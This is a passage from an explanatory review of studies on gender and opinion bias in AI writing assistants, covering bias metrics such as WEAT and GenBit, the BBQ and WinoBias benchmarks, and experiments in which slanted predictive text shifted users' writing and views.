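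Judges generally rated gender-assuming replies higher than dissonant, impolite, confusing and unprofessional ones, and were more willing to send them unchanged, even though interviewees had called gender-assuming replies a problem. The format of the test may explain part of this. "Let me know what he says", a reply that assumes a doctor is a man, is friendly and answers the email, and none of the five scales measured assumptions. The judges also had no real doctor in mind who might turn out to be a woman.

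Judges expressed more concern in their written comments than in their ratings. Robertson and colleagues counted more than 80 explanations that objected to an assumed gender, including one from a judge who thought the original reply was fine but changed it anyway. With 18 to 20 pairs in each category, the gender-assuming replies received about 1,300 to 1,440 ratings, so the objections amount to roughly 6% of the ratings. Judges probably noticed the assumption more often than that, because explanations were optional and they gave them for only 28% of their rewrites. But the 6% figure could be inflated if judges were trying to give socially acceptable answers, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

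The experiment measures how people react to a gendered reply when they see one. It doesn't show how often Outlook assumed someone's gender, because the researchers added the gendered words themselves, for example by changing "I hope you like it" to "I hope he likes it". The 84% figure is therefore misleading for this category, since the researchers introduced the bias into sentences that may have come from a working product.

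How likely users are to see a suggestion also depends on their settings. Outlook still offers three suggested replies, but Microsoft announced in *Text Prediction turned off by default in Outlook* (2025) that users would no longer see predictions while composing an email unless they turned the feature back on. Users who leave it off won't see biased completions as they write.

### Should a fair assistant adapt to identity?

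Blocking pronouns treats everyone alike, and people disagree about whether fairness requires this. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) use "invariance" for the principle that an assistant should behave identically towards different social groups. The alternative, adaptation, is that it should take relevant differences into account. The researchers varied names, parental terms, countries, features of African American English and informal spelling in short messages, recorded how three systems replied, and then asked 491 crowd workers in the United States which replies they would use.

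Two of the three systems were in commercial use, and both avoided gendered pronouns. One of these was built on the same published design as Outlook's. The third system, a research model without filters, used gendered pronouns. In the part of the study about names, 39.3% of the judges thought an assistant should never infer gender from a name, while others preferred replies that did. Some accepted "he" for "Dad" but considered a first name too ambiguous. Yet the judges preferred stereotypical pronouns about as often for Michael and Jennifer (41.1%) as for parents (43.9%).

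Judges were more willing to let an assistant adapt to someone's writing style than to a name, and they split fairly evenly over dialect. The judges who spoke African American English favoured adaptation more often than the others, but there were only 14 of them. Some judges thought replying in a sender's dialect would be considerate, and others thought it could offend.

Suppression also varied from case to case. The commercial systems' filters sometimes left a message with no suggestions, as happened with the name Adolph, the spelling "freeeezing", and the vast majority of country names. Lucy and colleagues warn that such gaps can imply that some groups need the service less. But some judges in the names study preferred no suggestion to a bad one. When judges found a reply unusable because it assumed that the sender was a parent, they wanted the system to block it 80.7% of the time.

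The disagreement affects what researchers can count as observed bias. A test that swaps one country for another and treats any change in the reply as bias relies on the invariance principle. One judge argued that an assistant should wish someone a fun trip to a tourist destination but a safe trip to a country at war. The test would count that difference as bias, even though the judge wanted it.

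## Automated bias tests and the peer reviews of 231 students

Robertson and colleagues needed 259 people to rate 132 pairs of emails and replies. An automated test replaces the raters with a formula, a fixed set of prompts or a grading model, so it can cover far more text. In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) used three formulas to look for gender bias inside one model, in the suggestions that several models made, and in the reviews that students wrote with them.

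### Five groups of reviewers

The students wrote peer reviews in German, describing the strengths and weaknesses of a business model and suggesting improvements. Fifty-two of them wrote 310 reviews of classmates' business models over three rounds in a university course. A dashboard beside the text box showed them advice based on features of their writing, such as sentence length, but never proposed wording.

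The researchers recruited the other 179 through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, because they did not want to risk harming students in a real course. Each participant wrote one review of the same ski instruction business. Forty had no help. The rest saw three possible next sentences at a time and could press tab to accept one. The sentences came from GPT-2 for 50 people, GPT-3 for 44 and GPT-3.5 for 45. The researchers had fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 11,925 earlier student reviews, but used GPT-3.5 as it was.

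Only the Prolific participants did the same task and were randomly assigned to groups, so the 40 people who wrote without help are the best comparison for the three groups that received suggestions.

### How the Word Embedding Association Test works

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training gives similar lists to words that people use in similar contexts. Researchers measure the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

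*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) used these cosines to build the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). The WEAT is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words such as names and pleasant terms. Embeddings trained on web text reproduced a range of biases already known from the human test.

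WEAT takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Here X could be male names, Y female names, A career words and B family words. Each name *w* gets a score:

*s*(*w*) = mean cosine of *w* with the words in A − mean cosine of *w* with the words in B.

The effect size compares the two sets of names:

*d* = (mean of *s* over X − mean of *s* over Y) ÷ standard deviation of *s* over all the names.

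Suppose "Paul" has cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 with "office" and "salary", and 0.1 and 0.3 with "wedding" and "children". His score is the first pair's average minus the second's, or 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If "Tom" scores 0.1, "Anna" 0 and "Paula" −0.1, the male average is 0.15 and the female average is −0.05. The difference is 0.2 and the standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.112, so *d* is about 1.79, out of a maximum of 2.

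A *d* of 1.79 is high, which means that the model separates male from female names consistently, but the gap may still be tiny. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so *d* would still be 1.79 if every score were a tenth as large.

The researcher tests for significance by regrouping the names in every possible way and counting how often the gap is at least as large as the original. Four names can form two labelled pairs in six ways, and only one of these gives a gap of 0.2. The *p*-value is therefore 1/6, or 17%, so the result is not significant despite the very large effect size. Real tests use longer lists, but the choice of words still affects the result. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

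### From single words to sentences and reviews

The Sentence Embedding Association Test (SEAT) applies the same formula to whole sentences, using the embedding for a simple one such as "This is Paul" instead of the embedding for "Paul". This suits newer models, in which a word's embedding changes with its context. May, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the test in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, but got mixed results and suspected that the test's assumptions did not always hold.

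GenBit needs no embeddings, so it can also measure bias in text that people wrote. It is part of Microsoft's toolkit for responsible AI, and Sengupta, Maher and colleagues (2021), in *GenBiT*, presented it as a way to measure gender bias in datasets. It counts which words appear near gendered words such as "he" and "sister". In the student study, "near" meant within ten words on either side. The score for a word *w* is

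bias(*w*) = log [P(*w* | male) ÷ P(*w* | female)],

where P(*w* | male) is the share of *w* among all the words found near male terms. If "manager" makes up 2% of the words near male terms and 1% of those near female terms, its score is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A positive score means that the word keeps more male company.

Averaging the formula's scores over a text can hide stereotypes, because positive and negative scores cancel out. If "nurse" has the opposite pattern to "manager", its score is −0.69, and the two scores average zero. A text that links managers with men and nurses with women can then get the same score as one with no stereotypes. Wambsganss and colleagues reported negative as well as positive averages, so they evidently kept the plus and minus signs when averaging.

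In German, "Sie" can mean "she" or the polite "you", and "Ihr" is similarly ambiguous, so the researchers removed the polite forms before counting. Three German researchers checked the processed text by hand.

### What the tests found at each stage

| Where the researchers looked | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of fine-tuned GPT-2 | WEAT: names with career or family | 1.57, linking men with careers |
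| | WEAT: maths or arts with gender | 0.27, linking men slightly more with maths |
| | WEAT: science or arts with gender | −0.56, linking men more with arts |
| | SEAT: six gender tests | Between −0.705 and 0.078, none significant |
| Suggestions | GenBit | GPT-2: 0.000092; GPT-3: 0; GPT-3.5: 0.000062 |
| Students' reviews | GenBit | No help: 0.065; feature-based advice: −0.024; GPT-2: −0.099; GPT-3: 0.115; GPT-3.5: −0.058 |

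Wambsganss and colleagues also applied versions of WEAT to the suggestions and found no significant bias. They concluded that GPT-2 contained gender bias, but that this bias did not pass into its suggestions or the students' writing.

It is unclear whether the models' embeddings were biased to begin with. The paper reports significant gender bias in GPT-2's embeddings, but later states that WEAT found no significant bias there. The SEAT version of the test with names and careers gave GPT-2 a score of 0.021, almost exactly neutral. The researchers could not examine the embeddings of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so they had no measurement of bias that those models might have passed on.

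Like the two emails in the 2023 study, the ski business gave bias little opportunity to appear. Reviews in the Prolific groups averaged about 290 words, of which only four to six were gendered. The analysed suggestions averaged 13 to 15 words, so many probably contained no gendered word. The authors acknowledge that the task was neutral and suggest that a medical case might have given a different result, because German has separate words for male and female doctors.

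The lack of a significant difference also does not show that the students' reviews were equally biased. The GPT-3.5 group's average score was 0.123 lower than that of the group without help, but scores varied so much between reviews that a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.35 to 0.11. The researchers would have needed about 1,700 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of showing that the groups differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Still, their study makes a large overall shift towards male or female associations unlikely, at least for reviews of this kind.

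### Fixed prompts and grading models

A fixed-prompt benchmark puts the same questions to every model and scores the answers. The best-known example for bias is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose "John", "Maria" or "not answerable" when asked who is strong. The passage doesn't show who is strong, so a model that picks John gets it wrong. Other items contain enough information for a definite answer and test whether a model follows the evidence when it conflicts with a stereotype.

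WinoBias tests whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to, using sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentences with "she". If the model correctly identifies the physician more often with "he", it is gender-biased by the benchmark's definition.

These questions are easy to score but unlike most requests to a writing assistant. The score can also depend on the answer format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared multiple-choice, rating-scale and open-ended versions of BBQ's gender questions. On questions with enough information to answer, a version of Llama showed significant bias in the multiple-choice and rating-scale formats but almost none in the open-ended one. Scoring may explain part of such a drop, because someone has to decide whether an open-ended answer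 counts as "unknown".

A poor BBQ score may not indicate prejudice. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Bias benchmarks often agreed only weakly with one another, and rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled those from reasoning tests more than those from other bias tests. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it misreads the text. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a commercial model, and an improvement in that score may partly reflect better reasoning.

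Researchers can use another model to grade longer text. In *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025) had ten models continue short stories, then asked GPT-4 questions about who had done what. They first tested GPT-4 on BBQ, where it answered 97% of the questions correctly and showed almost no bias. They warn that it may make more mistakes on longer passages. Their method also misses any stereotype that the questions don't cover. OpenAI has since used a grading model on real ChatGPT conversations.

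A grading model can also share the blind spots of the model it grades. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 largely failed to detect the bias in its own answers when asked to check them. Desai and colleagues found a more general problem in benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Two benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if both used a grading model, and sharing this method predicted similar rankings better than being meant to measure the same thing.

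### Do test scores predict bias in use?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether the WEAT score of word embeddings predicts bias in the programs that use them. They trained embeddings, made them more or less biased, measured them with WEAT, and used them in programs that resolved pronouns or detected hate speech. If WEAT predicted the programs' bias, their errors should have become more unequal as the WEAT score rose. There was a moderate correlation for pronouns with one type of embedding, but not with the other. In the remaining tests, the correlation was mostly absent and sometimes negative.

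Later work suggests that part of the problem was a mismatch between the tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the tasks themselves. WEAT then had a moderate to high correlation with bias in resolving pronouns, but still little or none with bias in detecting hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) tested a different internal measure, which correlated strongly with task results when both used the same dataset, but not when the internal measurement used a different one.

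The strongest challenge to the sceptics is *Bias after Prompting*, a 2025 Apple paper by Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues. They studied four openly available models using WinoBias. They first compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two occupations in each sentence, then gave it the same choice as a multiple-choice question. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model chose it with a male pronoun than with a female one. The two sets of results had correlations of at least 0.94.

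This shows that prompting a model does not remove its associations. But both measurements used the same sentences and the same two possible answers, so a close match is much less surprising than it would be between WinoBias and a job reference. The correlation also compares occupations within a single model, so it can help identify which jobs that model stereotypes, but not which of two models a company should choose. It doesn't measure the amount of bias either, since a simple prompt cut Llama 3 70B's average bias from 22% to 10% while the pattern across occupations stayed much the same.

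*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) addressed the choice between models. The researchers gave seven models three short tests of occupational stereotypes, which they call "trick tests", and three more realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. The models wrote each kind of text 30 or 64 times for each of 40 occupations, and the researchers counted the pronouns.

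Of the three versions of Llama 2 among the seven models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three short tests. The researchers scored each of the three realistic tasks in three ways, which gave nine comparisons. The middle-sized version was the least biased in only two of them, fewer than the three expected from picking a version at random. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a model that did well on bedtime stories did not necessarily do well on language exercises.

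Seven models from two families are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and the researchers wrote the "realistic" prompts themselves rather than taking them from users. But Jin and colleagues found a similar result with ten models, even when the multiple-choice questions and the stories used the same scenarios. In English, the models produced stereotyped continuations 10 to 18 percentage points more often than counter-stereotyped ones. Their bias scores in the stories did not correlate positively with their scores on the multiple-choice questions.

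*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found the same gap in newer models. Eight models each divided 100 points among levels of university prestige or types of school for people with various Chilean surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status options 62 more points for surnames associated with the elite than for common ones. The models then scored applications that were identical except for the surname. For five models, including Gemini, any effect of the surname on the score was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no model substantially favored elite surnames.

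The correlation between association and effect across the eight models was only 0.20. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so a strong link remains possible. The applications also included evidence about each candidate that could override the surname. A writing assistant lacks such evidence when it has to invent a biography from little more than a name, as ChatGPT did in the résumé experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues.

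Together, these studies support using a test score to predict behaviour on very similar tasks, but give little reason to trust a single benchmark as a measure of how biased an assistant will be when people write with it.

### The case for automated tests

Short questions with fixed answers produce reproducible results at scale, as *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias* (2025) points out, whereas free text is far harder to judge. A developer can run the same questions on every new version of a model and notice if something gets worse. Desai and colleagues' entire comparison took about 1,050 hours of processing on specialised chips, and they have published the results for others to reuse. Automated tests also find faults without exposing anyone to them, which matters when the users are students.

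Large tests can also find bias that smaller or more obvious ones miss. GPT-4 correctly answered that there wasn't enough information for 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, so Bai and colleagues designed less direct prompts. They asked eight models to pair words such as "wedding" and "office" with names such as Julia and Ben, and to assign one person to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. Across 33,600 prompts, they found stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

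Bai and colleagues also offer evidence that such associations can predict behaviour. When GPT-4's association score was one unit higher, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its earlier word pairings may have influenced the decision. It was also less biased when it considered one person at a time instead of choosing between two.

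A larger test is more likely to find a rare fault. Suppose an assistant produces a slur in one suggestion out of 10,000. If the 16 students in the 2023 email study saw 320 suggestions between them, there was about a 3% chance that any of them saw a slur. A test with 33,600 prompts would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one, if its prompts triggered the fault as often as ordinary writing does. A developer who suspects a particular fault can raise the chance further by writing prompts likely to trigger it.

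The prompts in automated bias tests make a bias easier to find, but they make it harder to work out how often users meet it. Suppose a test shows that an assistant guesses a stereotyped pronoun after 80% of sentences about an unnamed worker. If one suggestion in 400 follows such a sentence, users meet the bias in 0.8 ÷ 400, or 0.2%, of suggestions. If one in 40 does, the rate is 2%. Finding out how often such sentences come up requires records of what people write.

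## Stories written with stereotyped and counter-stereotyped predictive text

Writing logs also show how people respond to biased suggestions. For *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé logged every word that 414 people typed, accepted, edited or deleted while writing short English stories on their phones. In some stories the suggestions followed a stereotype, such as "he" for a president, and in others they contradicted it.

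The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific and kept those who finished the study and correctly copied a test passage. Of the 414 who remained, 74 wrote without suggestions. The other 340 saw up to three possible next words on a keyboard like an ordinary phone's. Everyone continued seven story openings, adding at least 100 characters to each.

In four of the openings, the writer chose the gender of a character, who was a doctor, a new president, a detective's partner, or the person Joe or Sherry was about to marry. The other three named a student, a teacher or a speaker at a town hall meeting, and the suggestions steered that person's personality or politics. Each writer in the suggestions group got a mixture of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped suggestions over the seven stories, because the researchers feared that people who saw only one kind would guess the purpose of the study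 and write differently.

### How the researchers steered the model and coded the stories

The suggestions came from Llama 2 7B, a small, openly available model. A hidden prompt instructed the model what to imply about the character, for instance that the president was a woman, and included two or three sample continuations. The software took the model's three most probable next tokens and extended each one to a complete word.

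A larger model, Llama 3 70B, coded the 2,865 finished stories. The researchers gave it each story with a statement, such as that the president was a woman or had a feminine name or pronouns, and it estimated the probability that the statement was true. They counted the statement as true if the probability was above 0.8. They also ran this check word by word, on both the stories and the suggestions writers had turned down. They counted a word as settling a character's gender if it raised the probability by more than 0.3, to above 0.8. For example, "Steve" would meet this test after "Joe was happy to be marrying", but "the" would not.

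Ten graduate students repeated 560 of these judgements. Their agreement with the model was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is adequate for comparing groups of stories but leaves some errors in individual ones.

### The president, from suggestion to finished story

One story opening was "In the first 100 days, the new president was determined to focus". The model suggested 838 words that would have indicated the president's gender, or about two and a half per story. Writers rejected these words significantly more often when they implied a woman, by 0.44 standard deviations. Since a yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, acceptance rates differed by at most about 22 percentage points.

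Across all the words they wrote, writers relied on the suggestions about equally whether the suggestions implied a man or a woman, and they resisted only the gendered words.

Writers may reject a pronoun without objecting to it, for example because they wanted "on" after "focus" instead of "her". The same is true of "his", so this cannot easily explain the gap. A more serious problem is that the statistical tests treat every suggestion as independent, although the model could offer "she" to the same reluctant writer several times. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than the tiny *p*-values imply.

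Baumler and Daumé published the ratio of men to women in the finished stories. Combined with their sample sizes, it gives these counts:

| Suggestions | Stories | Man | Woman | Gender not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 44 (59%) | 3 (4%) | 27 (36%) |
| Implying a man | 176 | 103 (59%) | 3 (2%) | 70 (40%) |
| Implying a woman | 162 | 57 (35%) | 24 (15%) | 81 (50%) |

Suggestions that implied the president was a man made almost no difference to the share of stories with a male president. Suggestions that implied a woman cut that share by 24 percentage points, but the share with a female president rose by only 11 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Stories that never stated the president's gender accounted for the rest of the change. Many writers who might have made the president a man seem to have left the gender unstated instead of accepting a woman.

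Some of the preference for men may reflect who has held the office. Von der Malsburg et al. (2020) studied the pronouns people use for an expected election winner. In the United Kingdom, where a woman was already in office and the clear favourite, people preferred to write "she". The team still concluded that language adds a bias beyond those that psychologists had already measured.

### Doctors, detectives and weddings

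The next table shows the ratio of stereotyped to counter-stereotyped characters. For the weddings, the researchers counted a partner of a different gender as the stereotype.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.67 | 34.33 | 2.38 |
| Detective's partner | 6.44 | 10.29 | 1.37 |
| Doctor | 6.33 | 7.56 | 1.23 |
| Joe's partner | 12.00 | 11.17 | 3.00 |
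| Sherry's partner | 5.67 | 8.25 | 1.44 |

Even with counter-stereotyped suggestions, stereotyped characters were more common in every case, though the difference was not statistically significant for the doctor or Sherry's partner. The counter-stereotyped suggestions significantly changed the stories in every case except Joe's wedding. Writers were more willing to give Sherry a wife than to give Joe a husband.

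The large jump from 14.67 to 34.33 for presidents is based on only three women in each group of stories. The researchers found no significant effect of stereotyped suggestions in any row, but with only 74 people writing unassisted, they could have missed a moderate one.

In the doctor stories, both kinds of suggestion seem to have added a gender where there would otherwise have been none. Among people who wrote without suggestions, about 70% never mentioned the doctor's gender, 26% made the doctor a man, and 4% made the doctor a woman. Among those who saw suggestions implying a man, 43% made the doctor a man, a difference that just missed significance after correction for the number of tests (*p* = 0.052). Suggestions implying a woman raised the share of female doctors to 20% and left the share of male doctors almost unchanged.

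### Weaker results for personality

Writers often ignored the personality traits the model suggested. Only 22 of 412 president stories had a threatening president, and suggestions of threatening policies did little to increase that number. In one exception, the president planned to round up and shoot everyone who had called him a fascist. When the model suggested a threatening woman, writers tended to keep the character female but not make her threatening. When it suggested an unsure male doctor, they wrote more male doctors but did not make them noticeably less confident.

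Both Mr and Mrs Brown, the teachers, were more often likeable than repellent, even when the model suggested the opposite. Suggestions that a student was unassertive influenced how writers portrayed both John and Abby, although the stereotype applies only to Abby. The town hall stories better matched the researchers' expectations. With conservative suggestions, Thomas was significantly more often conservative than liberal. Rebecca showed the same tendency, but it was not significant.

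Part of the explanation may be that the writers did not hold all the stereotypes used in the study's design, so some counter-stereotyped suggestions did not contradict anything they believed. In a survey after writing the stories, they rated groups as they thought their ten closest friends would. Straight women scored 69.4 out of 100 for competence and straight men 66.4, not a significant difference. For warmth, straight women scored 72.5 and straight men 42.8.

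Baumler and Daumé also looked for bias they had not deliberately introduced. Using an automated classifier, they found that stories written with suggestions portrayed Thomas as more of a leader than Rebecca. The gap was about 0.42 standard deviations both with and without suggestions, but it was statistically significant only with suggestions because that group was more than four times as large. The writers may therefore have supplied this bias themselves, although the researchers thought it might have come from the model.

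### Why a balanced model can give unbalanced stories

In the counter-stereotyped condition, the hidden prompt always specified a woman president. Few developers would consider that fair, and a model that suggested women half the time would presumably affect the stories less. The researchers therefore treat their result as an upper bound on the possible effect of debiased suggestions.

They estimated the effect of milder settings by drawing a straight line between the two extremes. Among detectives' partners whose gender was stated, 8.9% were women when all the suggestions implied men, and 42.2% were when all implied women. If a share *x* of writers gets suggestions implying a woman, the expected percentage of women is

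8.9 + 33.3*x*.

With *x* at 0.5, the model is balanced, suggesting women half the time, but only 25.5% of the partners in the stories are women. In the United States, 26.3% of detectives were women in 2023. To match that figure, the model would need to suggest women 52.2% of the time. If it suggested them 26.3% of the time, only 17.7% of the partners would be women. Whether the balanced model's output counts as biased depends on whether the standard is an equal split, which it falls far short of, or the actual workforce, which it is close to.

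The straight line is an assumption, and the bound applies only to this way of making suggestions. The model did not always suggest a gendered word when the writer could use one, and a tool that did so more reliably might have a larger effect. But a real keyboard could show "he" and "she" side by side, and the researchers suspect that writers would then choose "she" even less often.

They also warn of a feedback loop if developers train later models on stories written this way. Marking machine-written text for exclusion would not help, because people chose or typed the words. The detective figures give a rough idea of how the loop might run. Suppose a company retrained a balanced model only on the stories people wrote with it, and the new model suggested women as often as they appeared in those stories. It would suggest women 25.5% of the time, and the detective would be a woman in 17.4% of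 its users' stories. After a few more rounds, the share would settle at about 13.3%, almost the same as the 13.4% in stories written without suggestions. In this example, writers' habits entirely undo the developer's correction, though real training data is far more varied.

### What the writers could have noticed

The survey had no question about whether participants noticed biased suggestions, so the experiment provides no rate of perceived bias. It does suggest that the rate might be low because a writer who was already about to type "he" for the president can tap the suggestion without seeing a stereotype in it.

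Decision times offer little sign that writers stopped to think about gender. For the president and the doctor, writers took about as long over suggestions implying a woman as over those implying a man. For the untrustworthy detective's partner, they took longer when the suggestion implied a woman. Decision time is only a rough measure, since a writer can notice a stereotype and still tap the suggestion quickly.

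When the model suggested a woman, writers who rated women as more competent than men made the detective's partner a woman significantly more often than writers who rated women as less competent. They did not make the president a woman more often. The writers' own gender made no significant difference.

Unequal acceptance also makes bias harder to measure. If researchers count only accepted suggestions, a balanced assistant can look biased towards men because its users rejected more of the female suggestions. Scores for finished text, like those in the peer-review experiment, have the same problem. User reports could mislead in the opposite direction, since a writer who keeps getting "she" for a president might think the balanced assistant is the biased one.

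### Paid writers and single words

The participants were paid to continue someone else's story, and many probably had no plot in mind, which could have made them more open to suggestions. But warnings may have reduced acceptance. The instructions said that relying too heavily on suggestions might affect participants' pay (though everyone received the full rate), and 28.5% of those with suggestions saw a further warning after accepting more than 90% of the words in a story. Even so, the typical participant took about 45% of their words from the suggestions. People with only elementary English overrode suggestions the least, so biased predictive text may influence English learners more.

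Fiction also leaves more details for the writer to decide than most everyday writing does. Someone texting a friend about yesterday's appointment already knows the doctor's gender, so a keyboard's suggestions are unlikely to change whether they write "he" or "she", although they might influence whether the message describes the doctor as kind or decisive.

Writers can also easily replace a single word. In other experiments, longer suggestions have shifted the opinions people express, and they may work better against stereotypes too. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), 672 people evaluated the résumés of Jennifer and John, two candidates for a financial analyst's job, while an assistant suggested short phrases. The suggestions about John were always neutral. When those about Jennifer used traits associated with men, such as "analytical"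 and "ambitious", participants rated her as more competent, chose her as leader more often and offered her a higher salary, but were less willing to work with her.

The candidate in Liu and colleagues' study was already a woman, so writers could not respond to a suggestion by making her a man. Liu and colleagues also measured judgements of one person immediately after the writing task, whereas Baumler and Daumé measured the stories themselves. The two results are compatible because it may be easier for an assistant to change how people describe a particular woman than whether they imagine a woman at all.

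## Assistants built to take a side, and writers who did not notice

Baumler and Daumé knew which stereotypes they had put into their suggestions but did not ask the writers whether they had noticed any. Other researchers did ask. They had slanted the suggestions themselves, so they could compare the writers' answers with what had been on the screen, which was not possible in the 2023 study of 16 students.

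### Slanted reviews of restaurants and films

Early experiments biased the sentiment of suggestions, since a star rating shows what a writer thinks before any suggestion appears. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos had 38 people each write four restaurant reviews on their phones. The keyboard was biased towards positive phrases for two reviews and towards negative ones for the other two. Raters scored each sentence from 0 to 2 for positive content. The average was 1.22 with the positive keyboard and 0.98 with the negative one, a gap about three-quarters as large as the effect of one extra star. The amount of negative content did not differ significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" keyboard offered slightly more praise than criticism.

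The leftover praise came from the crowd-sourced training text, Yelp restaurant reviews that average 3.59 stars out of 5. The researchers corrected for this by training on equal numbers of reviews with each star rating, but the suggested phrases still tended to be positive. Raters judged suggestions for the start of a sentence more positive than the reviewer's own words in 164 of 263 cases. The researchers suspect that even one-star reviews contain some cheerful language, for instance about the friend who recommended the place.

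A software error prevented the survey about the suggestions from running, so this experiment did not properly measure whether participants noticed the bias. Their open comments were more favorable about the positive keyboard. One participant wrote, "At times I felt like the predictions were guiding my writing."

*How do people interact with biased text prediction models while writing?* (Bhat, Agashe and Joshi, 2021) reports a pilot with six film reviewers, most of whom sensed a bias. A larger study, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (Bhat, Agashe and colleagues, 2022), explains when people are likely to miss it. Fourteen writers in India reviewed a film with suggestions from a model trained on either favourable reviews, averaging 8.5 out of 10, or unfavourable ones, averaging 2.5. The researchers subtracted this average from the writer's own rating of the film. One writer, who gave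 a film 9 and got the unfavourable model, a gap of 6.5, complained that the suggestions kept calling it a very bad movie.

Most writers with a gap of less than about two points noticed nothing until the researchers told them. One who had given a film 1 out of 10 enjoyed "hating on the movie together" with the assistant, and thought its suggestions were negative because it knew the film was bad. Some writers with a moderate gap changed their reviews. One who had given a film 5 took the hostile suggestions to be the internet's general opinion and became more critical while writing.

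### 1,506 posts about social media

Fourteen people are too few to show how common this is. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned 507 of them to write unaided, 508 to use an assistant that argued social media is good, and 491 to use one that argued it is bad. When a writer paused, GPT-3 continued the text in grey, letter by letter, and the writer could accept each word with the tab key.

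The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction saying which side to explain. The model still followed writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Raters checked a sample and found that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side and 8% were balanced. When the model was finishing a sentence the writer had begun, only 62% of its suggestions supported the intended side.

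Five hundred judges labelled the sentences in the finished posts. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Each assistant made writers about twice as likely to argue its side. The estimates of this effect come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the positive assistant raised the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%, not the 57% that a ratio of probabilities would give.

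Convenience explains some of this shift. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38. But they also shifted the posts of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20, and participants typed 63% of their sentences entirely themselves.

The assistants also influenced what people said they believed. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. Given the group sizes, the 95% interval for that difference is about 4 to 16 points. Each assistant shifted attitudes toward its position by about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half its effect on the posts (0.5).

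### Who noticed the slant

The survey also asked those who had used an assistant what they thought of it.

| Answer | Assistant shared the writer's view | Assistant opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Agreed that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | About 20% |

As in the film study, people whose view matched the slant were the least likely to notice it. They were also the most likely to say the assistant had affected their argument, perhaps because they had accepted more of its suggestions. More than half of those whose view the slant opposed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

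The wording probably makes people look less observant than they were. The statement combines two qualities, as does the question about "biased or sensitive" suggestions in the study of 16 students, so a person who recognised a one-sided but sensible case against social media could have agreed with the statement. Jakesch and colleagues also waited until after the task to ask participants what they had believed beforehand, because stating an opinion first might have committed them to it. The assistants had slightly influenced those answers too, so some people in the "shared" column may have adopted the assistant's view during the task.

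The experiment also had no group with an even-handed assistant. Some people might have called even balanced suggestions unbalanced, particularly if they held strong views, so the results cannot show how many of the 30% noticed the slant and how many just disliked the suggestions.

### Five more topics

Most of the same team then tested whether the effect extended beyond social media. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The team preregistered both, recording its plans in advance. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026.

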